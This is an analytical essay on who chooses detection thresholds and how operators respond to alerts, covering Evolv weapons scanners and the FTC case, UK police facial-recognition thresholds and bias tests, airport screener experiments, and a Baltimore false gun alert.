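The stabbing in the FTC's complaint happened at a New York State school in October 2022. Officials then increased the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent, according to the FTC. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reports, citing the court filing, that this was double the previous rate.

The "50 per cent false alarm rate" here must mean that half the people without weapons set off an alert, not that half the alerts were false. If only half the alerts had been false, the other half would have been for real weapons, and the school would have found many weapons that morning.

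Suppose 1,000 pupils arrive within half an hour and each check takes a minute. If 25 per cent of pupils need checking, the school needs eight or nine guards; if 50 per cent do, it needs about 17. Officials may well have thought the extra checks worthwhile after a stabbing. But if they kept the same number of guards, either the queue grew or the guards made quicker or fewer checks.

Staff can cost more than the detectors. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one Utah district paid $280,000 for a four-year lease, or $70,000 a year, plus $250,000 a year for people to run the scanners. The district was satisfied and called the scanners an effective deterrent. The FTC says Evolv had advertised savings of 70 per cent on labour compared with metal detectors. A district that signed a contract expecting to save on staff could find that it couldn't afford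 the people needed to run the scanners at higher settings.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting, intended to detect more knives. The company warned that the setting would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. In its summary, the FTC says the setting was meant to reduce false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with Evolv's warning. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts and other ways of diverting harmless items by hand. The FTC argued in its complaint that these extra steps made the system more like a traditional, cheaper metal detector.

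The school officials did set the threshold, but only within the range of settings that Evolv had built. When that range proved too narrow for schools worried about knives, only Evolv could extend it. According to an IPVM headline, Evolv's false alarm rates range from 5 to 60 per cent across venues, presumably because visitors carry different things and venues choose different settings.

### What the FTC's case was about

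The FTC objected to Evolv's claims that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, not to its selling a detector that misses some weapons. In Ferguson's summary, the complaint alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that higher settings could detect them more reliably but raised false alarms to as much as 50 per cent. On the FTC's account, therefore, no single setting both detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings as Evolv had promised buyers.

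This matters for the third view because a choice of threshold means little if the person making it misunderstands the options. A principal who thinks a middle setting catches every weapon isn't knowingly accepting any misses. Her choice determines the trade-off, but she hasn't decided on it, and the same is true of the engineer who picks a default.

A federal court in Massachusetts approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers ten subjects:

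- detecting weapons;
- ignoring harmless belongings;
- doing both at once;
- doing so without visitors emptying their pockets or bags;
- accuracy;
- false alarm rates;
- the speed of screening;
- labour costs;
- tests and their results;
- any other important aspect of a product's performance, including its use of AI.

Evolv may still make claims about all of these, provided the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

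Evolv also had to let schools and districts cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless the customer had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or added units more than 45 days after starting to use the system. The order gives no reason for these exceptions. One plausible reason is that these customers had been able to see the false alarms before committing more money.

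All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but they disagreed about the right to cancel. Holyoak (2024), *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supports the complaint but argues that the FTC had no power under the law it was using to rewrite contracts. The schools had signed multi-year contracts with no right to cancel, so she saw the order as a refund of payments not yet due. Ferguson thought the provision was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts in future and returned no money already paid. Without a right to cancel, a school that found no suitable setting could choose the least bad one or stop using equipment it still had to pay for.

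Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The company's statement, carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), added that the case concerned past marketing, involved no financial penalty and might affect about 237 of its 5,323 units. Evolv has a fair legal point, since the FTC sued over advertising and no court has ruled on how well Express works. But the complaint did allege poor detection at average settings, so it's a stretch to say that performance wasn't in question. "Effectiveness" is also too vague a term here, because the product's results depend so heavily on the setting.

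Most Evolv customers seem to have stayed anyway. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, published by Hunterbrook, a news outlet affiliated with an investment firm, reported that schools were keeping the scanners. Some may have been content with the trade-off once they understood it.

### A test that the vendor helped to write

A manager needs a test to know what each setting misses. The best-known published test of Express came from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), a university centre in Mississippi. In March 2022, NCS4 gave Express an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv publicised the result as validation by a "fully independent third party".

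IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reports that Evolv paid for the NCS4 test, at about $20,000 according to two people familiar with the costs. Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons listed at $10,000 each. It wrote the first draft of the test criteria, which in IPVM's view gave far more weight to features such as working lights than to finding weapons. NCS4's report went through at least 14 drafts with Evolv's comments and changes, and lost more than half its pages. The public version gave only an average for weapons detection, and left out weaker results for some kinds of weapon and the evaluators' advice to be open about them.

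One of the disputed items was "Sensitivity Setting What-If Analysis", which sounds like something a manager choosing a setting would want to know about. One evaluator had given it 2 out of 3. Evolv told NCS4 that this was "a bit low", and the published report listed the item as unrated. NCS4 said it had removed the score because the evaluators gave no feedback on the item and hadn't observed it adequately. IPVM points out that the original draft included ratings from all three evaluators.

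Both organisations rejected the main charge. Evolv said it had only commented and had never asked for a change to a score. It also said that publishing weaknesses would give attackers a guide. NCS4 said it kept control of the document and that evaluators approved any changes to their own comments. NCS4 also said that such reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which undermines Evolv's use of the report.

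IPVM has a stake in its long dispute with Evolv, and "manipulated" is IPVM's word. But the FTC similarly alleged, in the second count of its complaint, that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and paid for luncheons without telling customers. The case settled, so no court has tested those allegations either. In July 2026, Evolv's website still listed NCS4 among its third-party tests.

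Evolv's argument for secrecy is partly right, since a public list of what a scanner misses at each setting would be dangerous. Evolv let customers and potential buyers read a private version of the report, with the full results, if they signed a confidentiality agreement, so a careful school district could learn about the trade-off before choosing a setting. Parents and pupils had no access to the full results, and the district couldn't have shared the results with them.

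### Police chiefs raise a threshold and lower it again

British police can use retrospective facial recognition to search for a suspect's face in a national database of about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a still image, perhaps from a doorbell camera or CCTV, and the software lists the people who look most like the person in it. A threshold determines who appears on the list.

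The Home Office bought the software from Cognitec and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test it. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, cites documents showing that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

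The exact dates are uncertain. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the police inspectorate found that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

The Home Office reports roughly 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, a fall from 56 to 14 per cent would reduce the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to about 3,500. Officers were using the same software and presumably similar photographs, so this is a clear example of one choice of threshold changing the results for everyone who uses a system.

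### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows what the council was choosing between. Using photographs of 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, the laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images. Some searches were for people whose photograph was in the database, to test whether the software found them. Others were for people who weren't in it, so any match was wrong.

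| | Wrong match at 0.9 | at 0.85 | at 0.8 | at 0.7 | Right person found at 0.9 | at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% | 91.9% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% | 98.9% |
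| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% | 98.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for women who weren't in the database were almost 100 times as likely to return a false match for Black women as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women was so close to zero. At 0.7 the ratio was only about five, but Black women fared much worse, because nearly three-quarters of searches for them returned a false match, compared with a tenth at 0.8. Someone who judged fairness by the ratio alone might prefer the lower threshold.

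Raising the threshold doesn't remove every difference between groups. At 0.9 the software made no wrong matches, but it found 83 per cent of the Black men it should have found and 99 per cent of the Asian men. A higher threshold shifts the burden from innocent people whom the system wrongly lists to victims and families of missing people whose cases it fails to help. At 0.85 the software found the right person in about 97 per cent of searches, and the laboratory judged that the differences in wrong matches were not statistically significant. On these figures 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise.

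The laboratory's rates can't explain why forces lost so many leads. If 56 per cent of searches return someone at a threshold of 0.7, those rates imply that about 35 per cent of searches are for people in the database. Even raising the threshold to 0.9 would then leave about 32 per cent of searches with a match, more than twice the 14 per cent that police saw.

Real searches differ from the test in two important ways. The police database has about a hundred times as many photographs, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. Real images are also often worse than the volunteers' photographs, and a blurred picture of the right person may get a low score. If the size of the database mattered more, most of the leads lost to the higher threshold were false and police were better off without them, but if image quality mattered more, the threshold hid many real suspects. The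 inspectorate found that both false and successful matches fell, but the published accounts don't give the proportions.

A police force could have checked this by comparing how many suspects it correctly identified before and after the change. But the inspectorate found that forces generally couldn't show clearly how the searches had improved their performance. The complaints may have been justified, but they were about the number of leads, which a low threshold can increase without helping police identify any more suspects.

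Unequal results also depend on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated the make-up of the people who would be wrongly listed in first place if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27 per cent of them, though they account for only about 7 per cent of arrests among the six groups. White men would make up 29 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent of arrests. The laboratory noted that the mix of people police search for can affect the result more than the algorithm's bias does. Thousands of officers determine that mix when they choose which images to submit, and changing the threshold does not affect it.

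### Who was told

People in the custody database had no practical way to learn that they had become more or less likely to appear on a list of suspects. Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the regulator did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, said it had learned of the bias only the week before. It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

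The government published the tests on 4 December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that "no decisions are made by the algorithm", because a trained operator and an investigating officer must check each match and look for other evidence. That explanation is relevant to whether somebody gets arrested, but it doesn't cover who chose the threshold.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. One clue is that, according to the summary, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, it does so only at thresholds of around 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

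The software version was also a choice. Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). If Cognitec is right, the police chiefs were choosing between biased results and fewer leads partly because the Home Office hadn't bought an upgrade.

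The Home Office has since chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's tests this software found everyone it should have and made no wrong matches, for any group, across a wide range of thresholds. Within that range, choosing a threshold would involve no trade-off, at least with photographs as good as the test ones. The third view would then be much less relevant to that system, because whoever picked the threshold would scarcely affect anyone. Grainy images from real cases will probably bring some of the trade-off back.

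The replacement has taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026, but according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, from November 2026, police won't be able to use it until 2027. Police have reissued training and guidance and still use the old software. Big Brother Watch wants them to stop using it "at biased settings". The government has announced a new law and an independent watchdog that could pause deployments. The inspectorate, which made 16 recommendations, couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

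### Whose choice was it?

In both cases the vendor determined the available settings, the deployer chose among them and the operators worked with the result. For the face searches, the deployer was more than one body. The Home Office bought the software, the police chiefs' council set the threshold, and individual forces got it lowered again. An officer running a search inherits the threshold, but officers as a group, unlike the people in the photographs, had enough influence to reverse a national decision in weeks.

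The school and the police both ended up with more alerts after complaints about misses, prompted by a stabbing at the school and a shortage of leads for the police. Citron saw the same tendency in the No Fly list. Half the pupils at the school had their mornings interrupted and could complain about it, but someone the software wrongly lists may never find out unless an officer comes to the door.

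These cases therefore support only a weaker form of the third view. Changing the threshold had a large effect, most clearly in the police searches. But the person who changed it had limited options and poor information, and sometimes little power to keep the change in place.

### Records that would settle it

A dated log of threshold changes would show who chose each setting. Each entry would need the old and new settings, the software version, who requested and who approved the change, and what error rates they had seen. The numbers of alerts and confirmed finds before and after each change would show its effect. For the New York school, such a log could show whether officials expected a 50 per cent false alarm rate or discovered it the next morning.

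Some of this information probably exists already. Evolv's portal tracks alert rates, and the company could presumably record each change of setting there too. The FTC's order requires Evolv to keep customer complaints and copies of its advertisements, but it doesn't specifically require a history of customers' settings. Anyone who wanted to know which setting a particular school had chosen would have to ask the school.

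Police record-keeping is patchy even for individual searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited as many searches as national rules require. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the ICO has recommended comprehensive logs of how forces use facial recognition. A log of searches would help, but it wouldn't show why police chiefs changed the threshold unless somebody also recorded that decision. The public knows about the 2024 reversal mainly because journalists saw internal documents.

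A school could publish its false alarm rate and the name of the person who approved the detector's setting without revealing the setting or what the detector misses. The police have less reason to keep their threshold secret. A burglar gains very little from knowing whether it is 0.8 or 0.85, because he can't tell what score a doorbell camera's picture of him will get.

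## What operators do when the system raises an alert

When vendors say that a person decides, they are making a claim about what guards do after an alert. A log of threshold changes would show how many alerts a setting produced, but not how the guards responded. Some evidence about the claim comes from two critics of Evolv, who have watched guards at New York venues, and from psychologists, who have tested more than 300 airport screeners on simulated detectors.

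### Following too readily, or not at all

A guard can misuse a detector by following it over other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes people with this bias as using the system as a shortcut in place of an informed decision. A guard might keep searching a man whose pockets are plainly empty because the detector's tablet is still red. He might also wave through a visitor who is obviously hiding something because the tablet shows nothing, which researchers call an omission error.

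The opposite mistake is the cry-wolf effect. After many false alerts, people start to ignore alerts, including the true ones.

Researchers measure how operators respond to the system with two quantities. Compliance is how often operators act on an alert, and reliance is how often they do nothing when there is no alert. A guard who ignores alerts and never searches anyone the system hasn't flagged has low compliance and high reliance at the same time.

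Even on the low setting at the invented stadium, nearly every alert is false and nearly every cleared visitor is unarmed, so the operator learns from experience to distrust alerts and to trust the system when it raises none.

Compliance alone doesn't show whether someone is using judgement. Suppose a system flags 100 people, 30 of whom are carrying a weapon. One guard searches 30 of the people flagged, picked at random, and on average finds nine weapons. Another judges every alert correctly, searches only the 30 people who are armed, and finds all 30 weapons. Both act on 30 per cent of alerts, so their compliance is the same. To tell them apart, we need to know whether they act on true alerts more often than on false ones.

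### Watching guards in New York

The best-known account of guards working with Evolv's detectors comes from two organisations that dislike the product: IPVM and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York group that campaigns and litigates against surveillance. They did the fieldwork together and published the results in March 2025. According to S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me*, they observed walk-through scanners at three museums, a performing-arts venue and a sports stadium, and at a popular bowling alley for comparison.

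The scanners flagged about one visitor in four, and up to 54 per cent on rainy days. The observers reported that none of these people had a weapon and that guards "routinely ignored alarms or responded with only a cursory check". They concluded that this made the alerts almost meaningless.

Both organisations had made up their minds about Evolv before they started. In the press release, S.T.O.P.'s research director called the technology a scam that was better at flagging umbrellas than weapons. IPVM's engineer said, more mildly, that the detectors needed to improve significantly. S.T.O.P. asked Evolv and the venues for comment, but the venues either didn't reply or declined.

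If guards ignored many of the alerts, the observers can't have known for certain that those alerts were false, because nobody searched the visitors. The observers were almost certainly right about nearly all of them, since so few people carry weapons into museums.

Hospital records support the figure of one in four. Hell Gate, a New York news site, reported that at least a quarter of visitors set off an alarm in every month of the hospital's seven-month pilot of Evolv's scanners, which ended in September 2022. The roughly 50,000 alarms led to 24 guns, 139 knives and 132 other potential threats, or one find for every 170 alarms and one gun for about every 2,100. In September, staff identified 345 potential threats, all but about 30 of which belonged to law enforcement officers.

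Other deployments produced far fewer alerts. When New York's police tried the scanners in the subway, they recorded 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4.29 per cent, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The police didn't say how long each scan took or how many officers it needed. Differences in the settings and in what people carried could explain much of the gap.

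Evolv's own material doesn't establish which rate is typical. Its *Lincoln Center for the Performing Arts Trailblazes Next-generation Security Screening* (2022) advertises a 70 per cent reduction in false positives at a New York arts complex that had used metal detectors and hand wands, but a percentage reduction alone doesn't show how many alerts remain. A venue that went from flagging 80 visitors in 100 to flagging 24 could make the same claim, and its guards would still see an alert for about one visitor in four.

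### Were those guards deciding?

The New York observations count against the second view, at least as an account of who gets searched. If guards routinely ignore alerts, an alert isn't itself a decision to search. Some visitors walked in because a guard ignored a red box, and a different guard might have stopped them.

It's less clear that they support the first view. For every alert at the hospital that involved a gun, more than 2,000 did not, so a guard who ignored an alert could have been making a sensible judgement about an unreliable machine. But if he ignored every alert without looking up, he wasn't judging individual visitors, and he would have let in the few who were armed.

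A guard's employer might also disagree with him about how bad a missed gun is compared with a needless search. By the cost rule from signal detection theory, a search with one chance in 2,100 of finding a gun is worth making if a missed gun is at least 2,099 times as bad as a needless search. Many managers would presumably consider a missed gun far worse than that. In that case, a guard who doesn't act on the alerts is replacing the manager's trade-off with his own, probably without either of them noticing.

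The cursory checks are harder to classify. A guard who pats the outside of a bag and nods has complied with the alert if we count checks, but he may have learned almost nothing about its contents. Guards also decide how thoroughly to search, and compliance figures usually leave that decision out.

Whether the guards were using judgement depends on what they would have done about a true alert, which the observers couldn't find out because they saw no weapons. "Routinely" could also mean that guards ignored a third of the alerts or nearly all of them. Experiments can do better on both points because the researchers know which alerts are true.

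### An alarm that people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. Each participant monitored a simulated quality-control process with the help of an alarm while doing one or two other tasks. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. The experiments are more than a decade old and did not concern security, but they isolate the effect of being able to check an alarm, which also matters at a gate.

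In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct. When at most half of the alarms were correct, most participants adopted one of two strategies, both of which involved ignoring many alarms.

Earlier researchers had found that some people respond to every alarm or to none, while others match the odds, responding to about 30 per cent of alarms if about 30 per cent are correct. Matching is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike, because either all of them are worth answering or none are. If 30 of 100 flagged visitors carry weapons, a guard who searches 30 at random will, on average, miss 21 of the weapons and make 21 needless searches.

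In the second experiment, participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against the underlying data, although checking took time away from another task. The benefit remained in the third experiment, where checking was more laborious. In the fourth, giving participants an additional task affected how they responded.

These experiments suggest that stadium guards, who can open the bag, should be fairly well protected against the cry-wolf effect. But guards also have to keep a queue moving, and the fourth experiment suggests that being busy matters. This would fit the cursory checks in New York, though the laboratory participants weren't guards and nobody has published a measure of how busy the New York guards were.

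Tackett (2026), a vice-president at the scanner maker Smiths Detection, writes in *Play it safe* that automation leaves stadium operators with less routine viewing but more judgement calls about ambiguous images, which can be more tiring. He recommends training and rotating staff to keep them alert. His description fits a system that refers only a few hard cases to guards, but when a detector flags every fourth visitor, the problem is the number of easy cases.

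### Airport screeners and the red frame

Airports offer a clearer test of the first view. Some X-ray machines for cabin bags use software that looks for explosives and draws a red frame around anything suspicious. In most countries, a bag with a red frame goes automatically to a hand search. In others, a screener first looks at the framed area and decides whether the alert is right. This closely matches what vendors mean when they say that the system finds patterns and a person decides.

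Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested this arrangement with 122 professional screeners and simulated X-ray images. (The lead author also publishes as Huegli.) They compared three imaginary detectors. One resembled the machines then in use, one raised fewer false alarms but also found less, and one was like the current machines but switched on for only a quarter of bags. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre where they did the work, gives these results:

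| Simulated detector | Bags with explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alerts that were right | Alerts screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current machines | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

In the last two columns, the share of alerts that screeners acted on is very close to the share that were right. This would happen if screeners acted on that share of alerts at random, or if they judged every alert perfectly. Their behavior fell between the two. They acted on true alerts more often than on false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. But with the detector that resembled current machines, they ignored about half of the true alerts for the hardest-to-see targets.

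Screeners did well on the easier targets, which they could mostly recognise for themselves. For the difficult ones, the detector's red frame was often their best evidence, but they discounted it because so many red frames had been wrong. The detector still helped them find difficult targets, but it would have helped more if they had trusted its alerts, since it flagged a larger share of these targets on its own than screeners found when using it.

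The screeners' scepticism would also have helped to keep queues short, because they dismissed most of the false alerts. Even with the detector that flagged 20 per cent of harmless bags, they sent only a few more harmless bags to a hand search than they did with the other two detectors.

The cry-wolf effect could be stronger at real checkpoints than in the experiment. CASRA estimates that one or two in 100 bags at a checkpoint contain a real or simulated explosive, and nearly all of these explosives are simulated ones used as tests. If a detector flagged 86 per cent of these bags and 20 per cent of harmless ones, only four to eight in 100 alerts would be correct, compared with about 30 in the experiment.

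### Harder images

The same group's 2022 experiment shows how much task difficulty matters. Huegli and colleagues tested 100 screeners, again from an international airport. Some worked without a detector. The others viewed either easier or harder images with a detector that flagged 75 per cent of bombs and 9 per cent of harmless images.

With the easier images, screeners acted on 58 per cent of the true alerts and 13 per cent of the false ones. With the harder images, they acted on 46 and 8 per cent. So they were four to six times as likely to act on a true alert as on a false one, which is good evidence that they used judgement. But they also rejected roughly half of the true alerts, and in both groups the screeners and the detector together found fewer bombs than the detector flagged.

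Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the detector missed, especially in the harder images. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm. That is plausible, but a screener who can't see a bomb will pass the bag with or without a detector. The figures for unflagged bombs compare only the two groups that had a detector, and each screener saw only four such bombs. Separating overreliance from difficulty would require knowing how often people without a detector missed the same four bombs.

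Huegli and colleagues also asked the screeners how much they trusted the detector. Their answers were not significantly related to how often they followed its alerts or relied on it when it raised none. Managers who want to know whether screeners take alerts seriously will therefore probably learn more from watching them than from a questionnaire.

### Where judgement added something

The group's most recent experiment gives a more favourable picture of screeners. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The detector flagged 75 per cent of the bombs, but screeners found 90 to 93 per cent. They must therefore have found many bombs that the detector missed, and would have found fewer by simply following it.

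The screeners also distinguished clearly between correct and false alerts. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence against complacency, and add that screeners can hardly become complacent when only 48 of 80 alerts are correct.

The results differ from those of 2022 largely because these bombs were easier for trained people to recognise. Screeners corrected both the detector's false alarms and its misses when they could see the evidence for themselves, but tended to dismiss its true alerts and accept its misses when they couldn't. The first view is therefore strongest for the tasks where people need the system least, because they could do them fairly well without it.

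Resolving alerts on a screen can also lead screeners to miss weapons elsewhere in the bag. In the experiment, some false alerts marked a harmless object in a bag that held a weapon somewhere else. Screeners recognised many of these alerts as wrong, but they still missed more of the harder-to-see weapons, by about eight percentage points. They may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the object in the red frame.

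That matters for weapons detectors that mark a place on the visitor's body or bag with a red box. A guard who looks only inside the box may find an umbrella and stop searching. The X-ray experiments don't show how often this happens at a gate, where the guard has the bag in his hands.

In all three experiments, dangerous items were far more frequent than at a real checkpoint, and the screeners knew they were taking part in a study. In the two later experiments, they had at most 15 seconds for each image, a limit that many airports use. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alerts to do more harm in real work, where dangerous items are rarer.

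### When alerts are nearly always right

Unlike guards at a museum, police officers who use live facial recognition in London get alerts that are nearly always right. They therefore have little reason to grow cynical about the alerts and more reason to follow one too readily.

The Metropolitan Police's few errors are consistent with this. Officers approached the wrong person after 8 of the 12 false alerts up to October 2025, whereas the airport screeners in 2022 acted on about a tenth of false alerts. The comparison is rough, because 12 alerts is a small sample and a person who is falsely matched does resemble the person on the list. Officers may also have no way to identify a stranger except by talking to them.

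Not every wrong stop shows automation bias, since the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson reportedly doubted the match. An experiment in which people only judge whether two faces match would miss a case like his, because an officer can correctly judge that they don't and still carry on with the stop.

CAOE's *CHIMERAS* describes an Arizona State University project, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, on how the design of the task affects face matching and bag screening. The researchers vary the order in which people and software give their judgements and whether the software explains its answer. They are collecting data from online volunteers and experts, and plan to test people at airports later. They have also had to improve the software, because some earlier models performed worse than the officers they were meant to help.

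### What would help

Reducing false alarms is the best-supported way to get screeners to act on alerts. In the 2020 experiment, screeners acted on 48 per cent of alerts when half were right, compared with 28 per cent when fewer than a third were. But the detector with fewer false alarms also flagged fewer explosives, so the gain in compliance was partly offset by explosives that triggered no alert.

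Better machines can reduce this trade-off. CASRA reported in 2021 that newer scanners might soon raise false alarms on fewer than 5 per cent of bags. Most alerts would still be wrong, because threats are rare. If one bag in 100 contained a test item, and a detector flagged 80 per cent of the bags with test items and 5 per cent of the rest, only about one alert in seven would be right. The share would be much lower at a museum, where there are hardly any weapons and nobody adds test items to the crowd.

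In all three studies, the Swiss researchers therefore recommend that screeners no longer decide whether a flagged bag gets a second search. Airports would either tell screeners to send every flagged bag or have the machine send it automatically. Screeners would still examine every image for anything the detector missed. Simulations suggest that airports could search 5 per cent of bags in this way without extra staff.

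This advice is a difficulty for the first view, because it comes from people who found that screeners do use judgement but don't think it is good enough to justify dismissing an alert on the basis of a picture. The screener would lose the power to prevent a search, but a human would still decide whether the bag is dangerous, with the much better evidence that comes from opening it.

A venue could give its guards the same instruction, but guards who can't keep up with the alerts will probably go back to letting people through without a proper check. The venue would have to reduce false alerts or hire more guards before the instruction had much effect.

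More time for each alert probably helps too, but the evidence is indirect. Manzey and colleagues found that extra tasks changed how people responded to alarms, but the screening experiments didn't vary the 15-second limit. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) lists workload, stress and fatigue among the factors that designers of human review rarely consider adequately. The paper is about consumer loans, but a guard standing in the rain in front of an impatient queue is at least as likely to experience all three.

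Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the system's answer might reduce automation bias, because they would have to commit themselves first. The Arizona team's work on the order of judgements should show whether it does. Even if it works, the method suits face matching better than weapons detection, because an officer can compare two photographs without the software's result, while a guard who hasn't seen the tablet can judge only what is visible, such as a person approaching with a handbag.

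Hiding the score is a less certain improvement. Many systems already do it, and the screeners in the Swiss experiments saw a red frame without a score. A high score might make an officer afraid to trust his own judgment. But if a low-scoring laptop and a high-scoring gun get the same red frame, he can't tell from the alert which needs more attention. The experiments didn't compare frames with and without scores, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

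Airports also use simulated weapons so that screeners regularly have something to find. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and inspectors send simulated weapons through the checkpoint. The software method wouldn't work with a stadium's walk-through detector, but a manager could occasionally send a colleague through with an approved test object. She would learn which alerts her guards ignore, and the guards would have experienced at least one true alert.

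## Gun-detecting cameras and face recognition at venue entrances

At a stadium gate, the guard who sees an alert can usually open the bag himself. Gun-detecting cameras work at a distance, and their alerts often pass through several people in different organisations before anyone reaches the person in the picture. Any of those people may be able to stop an alert or send it on. In October 2025, officials in Maryland cancelled a false alert within about two minutes, but police still handcuffed four teenagers because of it.

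### A bag of chips outside a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school system used Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches ordinary security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that when the software's score meets the threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff normally review the images and pass on anything that could be a gun. School officials then decide whether to involve the police.

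The times below come mostly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The dispatch time and the vendor's review come from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's software and monitoring staff | Flagged the object in Allen's hand, looked at an image and sent out an alert |
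| By 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| Soon after | The resource officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch | Sent officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer | Arrived at the school |

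The students say at least six police cars came and many of the officers had their guns drawn. Officers ordered the four to kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. In November 2026 the students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on their allegations.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search. The official timeline puts it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The order matters because, if the official timeline is right, people had already corrected the software's mistake by then.

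### What each person knew

Omnilert said the image its reviewers saw closely resembled a gun. A spokesperson told CBS News that it was "verified and forwarded within seconds" to the school system's safety team for assessment. Here "verified" can only mean that someone thought the image looked enough like a gun to need a second opinion. A recipient who doesn't know that could easily think someone had confirmed a gun.

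The three officials who gave the second opinion recognised the object as a bag of chips, according to the students' complaint. An automatic cancellation notice then went to everyone who had received the alert. There were 15 recipients, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to the Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education.

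The principal was one of the 15. She opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal told investigators she had tried to contact safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

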